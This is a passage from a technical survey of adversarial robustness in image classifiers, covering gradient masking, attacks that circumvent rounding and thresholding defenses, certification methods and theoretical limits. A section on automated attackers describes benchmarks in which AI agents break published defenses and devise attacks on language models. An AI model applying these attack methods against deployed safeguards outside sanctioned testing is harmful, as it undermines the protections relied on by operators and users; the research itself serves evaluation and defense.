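The masking they diagnosed came from saturated scores, not from the jumps. They could largely ignore the jumps because training such networks already requires a smooth substitute for them. Gradient descent can't pass through a rounding step, so the trainer replaces the step's slope with a smooth one. This is called the straight-through estimator, and Athalye and colleagues describe it as a special case of BPDA. An attacker can therefore reuse the substitute from any network trained by gradient descent with rounded activations, as EMPIR was. A designer could avoid this by adding the rounding after training, but the attacker could then use the unrounded version.

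Low-precision weights don't destroy the robustness gained from adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks with binary weights kept 39–42% accuracy under the improved attack, compared with 47–49% at full precision. Only the weights were quantized, so the result doesn't cover networks with jumps. On ImageNet, where designers usually keep the first and last layers at full precision, Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking, and ordinary PGD succeeded completely.

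Masking this strong also occurs in networks without quantization. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), on machine learning in voting, found it in a ResNet-20, an ordinary image network not designed as a defense. An iterative attack that could change every pixel to any value still left the network with 16% accuracy, when it should have left none.

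### Newer defenses and automated attackers

A prominent recent case is Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defense that feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes predictions from several of the network's layers, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. Its designers trained it without adversarial examples and still reported accuracy close to the best for adversarially trained networks. They also showed that attacks on it produce recognizable pictures, as earlier researchers had seen with truly robust models. For example, an attack aimed at "cat" adds cat-like features to the image.

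Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, added one technique after another and measured the accuracy left on 100 images from CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, searching on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
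| The same, averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 categories, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. The two sources of masking were the noise and CrossMax, which rescales the layers' scores and takes the third-highest for each label. Neither was a jump. Taking the third-highest of several numbers is continuous because two numbers are equal when they swap ranks.

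The first version of this evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, overstated the damage because of an error in its attack. The attack ran in stages, and each stage applied the limit on changes relative to the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, discovered the error. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished adversarial images and checking them with a separate program. The defense still loses most of its claimed robustness after the correction, but the error shows that reports of broken defenses also need checking.

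Attackers have also begun to automate this work. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defense needs its own adjustments. Nasr and colleagues observe that simple algorithms such as PGD break defenses of image classifiers far more effectively than any person could. Both can be true, since a program can search for adversarial inputs once someone has worked out what is blocking the search. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do that preparatory work.

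The agents tried to break 51 implementations of defenses from 46 papers, and an attack counted as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its original level. In the March 2025 version, the best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, defeated 11 of the 51. It got 31 defenses to run in a suitable form, obtained usable gradients for 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. When it could run a defense but not get gradients, the cause was almost always a component with no obvious smooth replacement. Jumps and similar obstacles can therefore stop an unskilled attacker.

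Other obstacles came from the code rather than the design of the defense. None of the agents defeated any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Messy code also explains much of the apparent resistance in the main set. The agents did much better on 24 further published defenses that Carlini and a colleague had rewritten as clean, simple teaching exercises, and the best agent defeated 18 of them.

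Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) used stronger agents for the final version, published in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 defeated 30% of the real implementations and 79% of the exercises, and several agents together defeated 37% and 87%. AI agents have become much better at software work since then, so these numbers probably underestimate what automated attackers can do now. Agents can also invent attacks. In *Claudini*, a 2026 paper on attacking language models, they devised algorithms that outperformed the existing ones. Some of the 63% of real implementations that survived may be robust, but survival is no evidence of robustness if the agent couldn't run the code. A successful attack in the benchmark also doesn't prove that the original defense fails, because Carlini and colleagues warn that they used simplified versions of some defenses.

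### How far the failures generalize

Most defenses without proofs, apart from adversarial training, have never faced a serious independent attack, so Zhang and colleagues put it too strongly when they write that these defenses "all end up broken without exception". In 2025, Carlini and colleagues counted over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. While assembling their benchmark, they found 211 clearly distinct defenses with public code, and there are more without public code.

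The studies from 2018 and 2020 contain only five defenses with obvious jumps: thermometer encoding, the input transformations, k-winners-take-all, the Fourier filter and EMPIR. All five failed, which makes it unlikely that most discontinuous defenses work, but the sample is too small to show that none do. Even if 45% of them worked, a random sample of five would contain only failures about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

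The five defenses were also not a random sample. Athalye and colleagues took every defense from one conference that met their criteria, so they couldn't pick easy targets. But conferences tend to accept defenses with impressive results, and as long as real robustness is rare, defenses selected for high accuracy under attack will mostly be ones tested with inadequate attacks. Tramèr and colleagues wanted variety, so they took only one defense from any group they expected to fail in the same way. They included k-winners-take-all because it took gradient masking to an extreme. They reported on every defense they had initially selected, so they didn't hide any that survived. In other work, failed attacks are less likely to be published. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers hardly regard even a successful attack on a single defense as a contribution.

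Continuous defenses also did just as badly. The ensemble of dissimilar networks, the error-correcting code and the random resizing all ended with accuracy near zero under attack. If almost every new defense fails, the failure of those with jumps is little evidence about jumps in particular. But designers who inferred robustness from the failure of gradient attacks were nearly always wrong, whether or not their defenses had jumps.

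Comparisons between similar networks with and without the jumps are more informative, and there are four:

| Jumps from | With them | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, adversarially trained | 30% accuracy | 47% |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 0.16% accuracy | 43.6% |
| Fourier filter | 14.8 pixels to fool it | About 15 |
| Binary activations, ResNet-18 | Under 0.1% accuracy | 0% |

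The jumps brought no meaningful gain in any of the four comparisons, and in two the network with jumps did much worse. The comparisons are imperfect because the figures for k-winners-take-all come from different attacks, and the binarized network also differs from the ordinary one in its weights. In the first two rows, the networks with jumps had been trained on ineffective attacks, so their worse results may be due to the training and not to the jumps. Finding out would require training a thermometer-encoded network on examples made with BPDA, which is computationally feasible, and then attacking it again. Athalye and colleagues explained why the original training had failed but did not report such an experiment.

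Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of these techniques may well improve robustness, but that a convincing claim would need a strong adaptive evaluation. No discontinuous defense in these studies passed one. The studies report how often attacks succeeded, and sometimes how large a change they needed, but not how far the test images lay from the nearest jump. That distance differs greatly between discontinuous components, such as one that rounds its input coarsely and a layer whose winners change with every tiny step.

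## When rounding the input protects and when it does not

A defense that rounds each pixel jumps halfway between neighboring levels, so anyone with the images can calculate how many pixels an attacker can push across a jump. Few pixels can be pushed across in handwritten digits, and rounding gives them real protection as long as the attacker's budget limits the change to each pixel separately. Rounding helps very little on color photographs because many of their pixels can be pushed across.

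### What rounding does to a small change

Suppose a defense rounds pixel values to multiples of a step q, and an attacker shifts every value by δ, which is smaller than q. If the values are spread evenly, each has a probability of δ/q of crossing a rounding boundary. The rounded value changes by q if it crosses and stays the same otherwise. The average change is therefore (δ/q) × q = δ, the same as without rounding.

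With k levels between 0 and 1, the step is 1/(k − 1). For δ = 8/255, or about 0.031, the numbers are:

| Levels | Step q | Values that jump | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3.1% | 0.031 |
| 8 | 1/7 | 22% | 0.031 |
| 16 | 1/15 | 47% | 0.031 |
| 32 | 1/31 | 97% | 0.031 |

A linear classifier adds up these changes. In the example used to explain thermometer encoding, with 3,072 pixel values and weights of ±0.01, the score moves by 0.96 without rounding. With eight levels, about 675 of the values jump, but each jumps by 0.143, so the expected movement is still 0.96. The actual movement varies little from image to image because so many values contribute. If the values are independent, its standard deviation is about 0.03 with eight levels and 0.10 with two.

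Rounding can even help an attacker who must keep the total change to the input within a Euclidean distance limit, because the attacker can concentrate that change on values close to a jump. With eight levels, moving a value from 0.070 to 0.072 changes the rounded value from 0 to 0.143, about 70 times the original change.

The calculation assumes that the network is linear, but real networks aren't, and one trained on rounded images may learn to use them differently. It also assumes that pixel values are evenly spread, and they may be far from it.

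### Pixels that are nearly black or white

MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, is the best-known exception. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of its pixels are close to 0 and 8% are close to 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with the threshold at 0.5. A shift of 0.3 raises a black pixel only to 0.3 and lowers a white one only to 0.7, so neither flips. Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can flip, which on these figures is about 7.5% of them, or 59 of the 784 in an image.

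Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved how much a threshold can help on data like this. In their model, every pixel is exactly −1 or +1. The two classes have opposite patterns, and each pixel matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. One training image is enough to learn a linear classifier that misclassifies at most 1% of unaltered images. But learning one that also withstands attacks takes many more training images, and no linear classifier withstands attacks above a fairly small budget.

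Thresholding each pixel at 0 removes the problem. A shift smaller than 1 cannot move a pixel from −1 or +1 across 0, so the threshold restores the original image exactly. The classifier learned from one image then misclassifies at most 1% of images under any attack with a budget below 1, even if the attacker knows everything about the defense.

Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which each pixel follows a bell curve around its class average. For a fixed budget, robust learning on this data needs more training images than ordinary learning, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels. This holds for every learning algorithm, so adding thresholds can't avoid it.

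Their experiments showed the same contrast. A layer of thresholds gave nearly the best robustness then known on MNIST at ε = 0.1, with no other change to the network or its training, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

### Rounding on five sets of images

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of rounding on five sets of images. They rounded MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to two levels and the others to eight. They attacked the rounded models with BPDA, using a stand-in that blends smoothly between levels, and the unrounded models with PGD. Fashion-MNIST consists of small gray pictures of clothing, and GTSRB of German traffic signs. In the table, "plain" means trained without adversarial examples.

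| Images and training | Budget ε | Under attack, unrounded | Under attack, rounded | Unaltered images, unrounded | Unaltered images, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 0.3 | 0% | 75.39% | 99.17% | 98.76% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 92.72% | 97.32% | 98.40% | 98.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain | 0.1 | 0% | 38.07% | 91.18% | 77.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 0.1 | 71.53% | 66.52% | 86.26% | 82.68% |
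| CIFAR-10, plain | 2/255 | 4.20% | 9.12% | 95.01% | 83.66% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 45.50% | 46.80% | 87.25% | 86.51% |
| GTSRB, plain | 8/255 | 7.83% | 18.28% | 97.35% | 95.06% |
| GTSRB, adversarial | 8/255 | 74.34% | 74.46% | 94.11% | 93.08% |
| ImageNet, plain | 1/255 | 27.50% | 30.80% | 94.50% | 88.10% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 4/255 | 5.20% | 12.90% | 96.40% | 94.00% |

With rounding, an otherwise defenseless MNIST network kept three quarters of its accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, rounding raised a plain network's accuracy under attack by five percentage points but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by eleven. It raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack by 1.3 points, a gain small enough that it may not be real. BPDA often needs more steps than PGD, but both took 40 here, so the attack on the rounded model may have been weaker. The ImageNet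 result for the plain network is weak evidence because the attack took only one step.

Rounding helped plain networks more when Chen and colleagues retrained them on rounded images. On CIFAR-10 with two levels, accuracy under attack rose from 4.20% to 46.44%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell to 80.38%. The gain is far larger than the linear calculation would suggest, although it is still only a gain in accuracy under attack. Adversarial training without rounding performed better, with about the same accuracy under attack at four times the budget and 87.25% accuracy on unaltered images.

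Evenly spaced levels can fit the data poorly. If every image were a single pixel, near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other, a cut at 0.5 would make the two classes identical. Chen and colleagues therefore also chose levels from the data, repeatedly taking the most common color that was not too close to those already chosen. With 300 colors on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 7.6% for the plain network and 46.9% for the adversarially trained one, so choosing levels from the data didn't help. They point out that the same reasoning applies to thermometer encoding, which failed on CIFAR-10, because it also sorts pixels into levels.

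### Separable colors and the fivefold gain

Chen and colleagues explain the results by arguing that a set of levels must be both separable and representative. Separable levels are far enough apart that an attacker can't push a pixel from one to another, and representative levels let a classifier still recognize the rounded images.

Black and white meet both conditions on MNIST. CIFAR-10's colors do not form separate clusters, and more than 1.5 million training pixels lie within 8/255 of a single color. Rounding to a few widely spaced levels therefore discards detail that the classifier needs, while rounding to many closely spaced levels lets a small perturbation change the rounded value of most pixels.

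They also proved a theorem for images that do have separate clusters. Suppose each image starts as an arrangement of a few true colors that differ by at least Γ, and noise then moves each pixel by at most Γ/8. Suppose also that each of the defender's levels lies within ν of a true color, and that Γ is greater than 16ν. Then an attacker with a budget of 5ν can't change the rounded image:

1. The noise, the attack and the error in the level itself put the pixel at most Γ/8 + 5ν + ν from its own level.
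2. They leave it at least Γ − Γ/8 − 5ν − ν from every other level.
3. Because Γ > 16ν, the pixel is still closest to its own level, and rounding returns that level.

The model after the rounding step only has to tolerate color errors of up to ν, while the whole system tolerates attacks of 5ν. Chen and colleagues call this a fivefold boost, but the factor of five comes from the condition Γ > 16ν and isn't a measured improvement. By the same reasoning, the system tolerates any attack smaller than 3Γ/8 − ν, which is 0.375 if the true colors are black and white and the levels match them exactly. This holds only if every pixel is within 1/8 of black or white, and the gray pixels in an MNIST image are not.

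### Checking every rounded image

The gray pixels also determine how much anyone can prove. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker could switch 47 of the 784 pixels in the median MNIST image, which gives 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, possible rounded images. For the median CIFAR-10 image with 300 colors, the number is about 10⁶⁸⁴.

When the number is small enough, it yields a certificate. A program lists every rounded image the attacker could produce and runs the classifier on each. If the label is always right, no attack within the budget can succeed. The jumps help here, because they reduce an infinite number of altered images to a finite number of rounded ones. Chen and colleagues ran this check on the 10,000 MNIST test images, with two levels and an adversarially trained network:

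| Budget ε | Certified | Some rounded image gets a wrong label | Too many to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At ε = 0.1, the simple check beat 94.18%, the best certified result at the time. This result doesn't depend on any attack having failed, so it is strong evidence that a discontinuous component can give real protection. At ε = 0.3, the program left most images unchecked because each had more than 2²⁵ (about 34 million) rounded versions. Robust accuracy there is known only to lie between 4.31% and 97.24%, the accuracy that remained under the attack.

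### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi proposed rounding as a defense in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). They reasoned that images store more color detail than a classifier needs, and that removing the excess would leave attackers less to exploit. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they acknowledged that squeezing alone isn't a reliable defense and focused on using it to detect attacks.

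Xu and colleagues' detector classifies an image twice, once as it arrived and once after squeezing it by rounding or smoothing. As the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes it, the detector flags the image if the two predictions differ by more than a fixed threshold. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. The Carlini/Wagner attacks in those tests were not designed to evade the detector, and according to the review, Xu and colleagues conceded that an attacker who knew the squeezers might get past them.

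*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes an attack designed for rounding used on its own. With MNIST pixels rounded to two levels, the attack fooled the classifier on every image. The average Euclidean size of the change was 3.86, compared with 1.38 without rounding. Rounding appeared to make attackers change the image almost three times as much, but a stronger attack might have succeeded with a smaller change.

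### Thresholds that networks learn

Networks can also learn thresholds through training. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of an adversarially trained MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three computed ReLU(αx − β) from a single pixel x, with α and β constant. The output for a dark pixel stays 0 until the attacker raises αx above β.

A function can absorb small changes without a jump if it is flat where most of the pixels lie. For example, a function that is 0 up to 0.4, rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.6 and stays there is continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of 5. With a budget of 0.3 per pixel, it removes every change to pixels below 0.1 or above 0.9. Rounding at 0.5 is slightly better, since it protects pixels below 0.2 and from 0.8 upward.

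Mądry and colleagues tried building the learned features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the network on every test image. This is probably because their filters' output stays constant only for dark pixels, so changes to bright pixels still get through. Schmidt and colleagues' threshold layer worked without adversarial training, but it had to withstand only perturbations of up to ε = 0.1.

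### When the attacker's change is measured differently

Thresholds work well on MNIST when the attack budget limits each pixel separately, but other budgets allow large changes to a few pixels. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked several models under three kinds of budget and scored each model by the strongest attack on each image. They tested ordinary networks and their own "analysis by synthesis" model, which learns to generate each digit and picks the digit that best explains the image.

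| Model | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Euclidean distance up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels changed freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, two-level rounding | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, two-level rounding | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The last two rows are the best comparison because their models differ only in the rounding and a small adjustment to the scores. Rounding raised accuracy from 8% to 77% under the per-pixel budget but halved it under the Euclidean one.

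The reason is that rounding can enlarge an attacker's changes. Raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.5 makes it round to white, so the network receives a change of 1. An attacker limited to a Euclidean distance of 1.5 can flip nine black pixels this way, since 9 × 0.5² = 1.5². These flips move the network's input by a distance of 3. Gray pixels need even smaller changes to flip.

These results also cast doubt on the apparent gain from feature squeezing. For half of the images, a Euclidean change of 0.9 or less was enough to fool Schott and colleagues' rounded network, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary network. The two studies differ in both their networks and their attacks. Schott and colleagues adjusted every adversarial image by setting each pixel either back to its original value or to exactly 0.5, which produces the same rounded image with the least change.

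Adversarial training against one kind of budget can produce masked gradients under another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain how this happens with learned thresholds. Under the per-pixel budget used in training, the attacker can't activate most of the thresholds. Under a Euclidean budget, the attacker can push a black pixel past its threshold, but the slope is zero until the pixel gets there, so PGD misses this attack. Schott and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' network under the Euclidean budget and measured 88% accuracy against the iterative gradient attack, but 37% against the label-only Boundary Attack.

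Tramèr and Boneh found that their own network trained against per-pixel changes kept only 11.3% accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 2, compared with 8.5% for a plain network. Networks trained against several kinds of attack at once again learned thresholds that resisted per-pixel changes and masked the gradients for the other attacks, and the best kept about 50% accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that networks with more threshold filters were more vulnerable to label-only attacks, and that a training method that produced fewer of these filters did better.

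A threshold can also remove changes that ought to alter the answer. A person can plainly see a stroke drawn at a brightness of 0.45, but a threshold of 0.5 erases it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows pairs of MNIST images that people label differently but that become identical after thresholding. A model that receives the thresholded images must give both the same label, so it is wrong about at least one of them, even though it counts as robust to per-pixel changes of nearly 0.5.

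### Models made entirely of thresholds

The number and position of thresholds matter even more in models that use thresholds throughout. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that compare each input value with fixed thresholds and look up groups of the resulting yes/no answers in tables. The tables record which patterns occurred in training, and the network predicts the label with the most matches.

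On MNIST, random noise of ±0.1 on every pixel only lowered the accuracy of a network with four evenly spaced thresholds per pixel from 94.80% to 94.71%. A targeted attack that moved pixels just across a threshold was much more effective. With a Euclidean budget of 3, it succeeded on 62% of images when there was one threshold per pixel, 75.5% with two, 90% with four and 95% with six. The extra thresholds barely affected accuracy on unaltered images, which stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%.

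Placing the thresholds where the data are densest was even worse. For a pixel with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, four thresholds placed this way all fall between 0.75 and 0.85, so a shift of 0.1 can cross all of them. The accuracy of one network with these thresholds fell from 95.20% to 10.12% under the random noise. With evenly spaced thresholds and no other changes, the network scored 94.16% on unaltered images and 94.33% under the noise. Thresholds make a network more robust when they are in the gaps between clusters of values, as 0.5 is on MNIST.

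Coutinho and colleagues also derived a certificate based on n, the number of tables fed by thresholds within ε of the input. At worst, the leading label loses one match and a rival gains one in each of these tables. If the leading label is ahead by more than 2n matches, no attack within ε can change the answer. With five affected tables, for example, a lead of 11 is enough.

Decision trees are a more common model of this kind. A tree applies a series of tests such as x₁ ≥ 0.62, so each final answer, or leaf, covers a box of inputs. A program can find the exact margin under a per-feature budget by measuring the distance from the input to every box with a different label and taking the smallest. If the input is (0.50, 0.50) and one such box covers x₁ ≥ 0.62 and x₂ ≤ 0.45, the attacker has to move x₁ by 0.12 and x₂ by 0.05, and the distance to that box is the larger of these, 0.12.

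*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that verifying one tree takes time proportional to the tree's size. Practical systems add up the outputs of many trees. The program then has to consider every combination of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes overlap near the input, and this problem is NP-complete in general. Testing whether a combination is possible only requires checking pairs of boxes, because boxes with parallel sides share a common point whenever every two of them overlap. The paper's algorithm groups the trees and combines their boxes step by step, and it can stop early with a valid lower bound. On ten datasets it was hundreds of times faster than an earlier exact method, and its bounds were tight even for models with hundreds of deep trees. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) extends certification to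 other measures of change, including Euclidean distance, and uses the bounds in training.

### Certifying a rounded network

A network with rounded internal values needs its own robustness proof. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* that a network proved robust in ordinary arithmetic can become vulnerable once engineers round its numbers. The proof covers only the original function, and rounding can move the boundary between labels.

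Interval bound propagation carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Rounding never reverses the order of two values, so it is enough to round both ends of the range. In the two-pixel classifier with ε = 0.045, each pixel of the stop sign at (0.50, 0.50) ranges from 0.455 to 0.545. Rounded to the nearest tenth, both ends become 0.5. The score with the constant 1.38 is then 0.12 for every permitted change, which proves that the answer is safe. With ε = 0.06 and the original constant, the range from 0.44 to 0.56 becomes 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest possible score is then −0.05, so the proof correctly fails.

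In a deep network the ranges widen from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify safe inputs. Lechner and colleagues therefore train the network to keep its ranges narrow. They also give a complete procedure, which always ends with a correct answer but can take a long time.

Exact checking works best on small networks. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) uses a solver, a program that determines exactly whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can hold together. The binarized MNIST network it tested had at most 50 units in each layer after the input and was 90% accurate. The best version of the solver settled 458 queries about whether a slightly altered digit could be mislabeled.

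### Averaging the jumps away

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger models because it never looks inside them. As *Position* (2025) describes the method, it adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the winning label gets a share p of the votes and the runner-up a share r, the answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

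(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(r)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p = 90% and r = 10%, the certified distance is 0.32. The shares come from a finite sample, so in practice the program uses a cautious estimate of each, and the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

The classifier can be arbitrarily discontinuous. For example, suppose a hard threshold answers "yes" from 0.5 upward and the input is 0.82. With σ = 0.25, about 90% of the noisy copies get a "yes". That share falls gradually as the input moves down toward 0.5, and reaches 50% exactly at the threshold. The certified distance of 0.32 therefore equals the true margin. In more complicated models, it is only a lower bound on the margin.

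Each label's share varies continuously with the input even though the single answers jump, and the certificate depends on how slowly the shares vary. Smoothing therefore gets its guarantee by removing the discontinuity, and theorems about continuous functions apply again to the smoothed shares. Only the final answer still jumps, at inputs where two labels tie.

Attacks on a smoothed system should never push accuracy below the certified level for the same budget. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under attack with certified accuracy for a network intrusion detector. Accuracy under attack was higher in every test, in one case 100% against a certified 70%. The paper concludes that the certificates are conservative, but some of the gap may reflect a weak or mismatched attack. The adversarial examples came from a different model,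 and their budget limited the change to each feature, while the certificates limit the Euclidean distance of the whole change.

Certified accuracy has risen sharply for some budgets. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives results on CIFAR-10 for a budget that limits the sum of all changes to the pixel values:

| Total change | Earlier smoothing with uniform noise | New method |
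|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.8% | 84.3% |
| 1.5 | 50.3% | 80.2% |
| 3.0 | 29.2% | 76.1% |

A total change of 3 is enough to turn one black pixel white, since each pixel has three color values. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 is a total change of about 96, so these certificates give no guarantee against the per-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 described above.

The new method is also faster, because it replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network near the input. This shortcut does not suit a network that rounds its input, because the output is then constant near almost every input. The linear approximation is flat there, so the calculation would miss the jumps that the noise reaches, much as CLEVER went wrong by relying on sampled gradients. Ordinary smoothing avoids this error because it runs the real model, including the rounding step, on every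 noisy copy of the input.

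## Limits that hold for discontinuous defenses too

The trilemma assumes a continuous wrapper, so a discontinuity is enough to escape it. Several other impossibility results don't assume continuity. They depend on facts that a hard threshold doesn't change, such as how the inputs are distributed or how long a filter may run.

| Limit | What it requires | Does a jump avoid it? | What does avoid it |
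|---|---|---|---|
| The trilemma | A continuous wrapper on a connected space | Yes | A jump, or often just a lower τ |
| Concentration of measure | Widely spread inputs | No | Data in small, well-separated regions |
| Too few examples | A rule that the defender has to learn | Sometimes | More data, or a rule known in advance |
| Fast filters | A filter much faster than the model, and a cryptographic assumption | No | A filter with as much computing time as the model |
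| Undecidability | Exact judgments about programs of any length | No | Refusing whatever the filter can't verify |

### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that contains half of the space. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. For example, the number of heads in 10,000 fair coin flips has a standard deviation of 50, so it is nearly always between 4,850 and 5,150. About half of all sequences have at least 5,000 heads, and turning over at most 150 coins brings almost any other sequence into that half.

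Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, derived a limit on classifiers from this. They use a concentration function α(b), the largest share of the space that can lie farther than b from a region containing at least half of it. Their theorem has two parts:

1. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Suppose instead that at least half lay farther away. Every error would then be farther than b₁ from that half, but only a share α(b₁) of the space can be so far away, and the errors take up more than that.
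2. If α(b₂) is at most γ, then at least 1 − γ of all inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error. This follows from applying the definition again to the region within b₁ of an error, which contains more than half of the space.

The theorem's only condition on the classifier is that its set of errors has a well-defined probability, so the classifier may round its inputs or contain any number of thresholds. If a filter is placed in front of a model, the theorem applies to the filter and model together.

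### Random strings of 10,000 bits

Suppose the inputs are strings of 10,000 random bits and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. Let d(x) be the number of bits an attacker has to flip to turn x into a string that the classifier gets wrong. Flipping one bit of x changes d(x) by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality, which Mahloujifar and colleagues quote, applies to every function with this property. The probability that d(x) is at least b below its average is at most exp(−2b²/n), where n is the number of bits, and the same bound holds for being at least b above average.

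1. The strings that the classifier gets wrong have d(x) = 0, which is a below average, and they make up 1% of the total. So 0.01 ≤ exp(−2a²/n), which means that a is at most √(n · ln(100)/2), or about 151.7.
2. With b = 151.7, exp(−2b²/n) is 0.01. At most 1% of strings therefore have a d(x) of a + 151.7 or more.
3. For at least 99% of strings, d(x) is below 151.7 + 151.7, or about 303.5.

An attacker can therefore reach an error from 99% of strings by flipping fewer than 304 bits, about 3% of the string. An error here means a wrong answer about the altered string, so the result holds even if the flips change the right answer.

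Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, lowered the number to about 234 by working out which sets of errors are hardest to reach. These sets are balls, meaning all the strings within some distance of a single string. A hard threshold can produce such a set. If a classifier errs whenever a string has at least 5,117 ones, it errs on 1% of strings. Since 99% of strings have at least 4,884 ones, 233 flips are enough to reach an error from any of them. A defender can't do better by arranging the errors differently.

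Greater accuracy helps little. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the McDiarmid bound only from 304 to 415 flips. The bound doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, which a defender can build if they know the exact rule. Because the bound grows with the square root of the string's length, n, it falls from 30% of a 100-bit string to 0.3% of a million-bit string.

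An attacker can also find these errors. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that run in polynomial time when the parts of the input are independent, as random bits are, and the initial error rate isn't negligible.

### Images as points in a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit that applies even to a classifier with no errors on unaltered inputs. They treat an image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, where 1 is the density of points spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube, then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within a Euclidean distance ε, with a probability of at least

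1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a typo in the original statement, and this version includes the correction.

If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, then U = 2, and with ε = 1 the probability is at least 98.6%. In a CIFAR-10-sized image, which has 3,072 values, an attacker can reach ε = 1 by changing each value by only 0.018. The bound requires only that the classifier divide the cube into regions with well-defined volumes, as hard thresholds do.

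The theorem guarantees much less when the budget limits each pixel separately. Suppose the two classes differ in whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5, and the classifier applies that threshold. With ε = 0.031, an attacker can change the label of only about 6% of images. Shafahi and colleagues note that such examples exist, so a better proof could not remove this weakness in the theorem.

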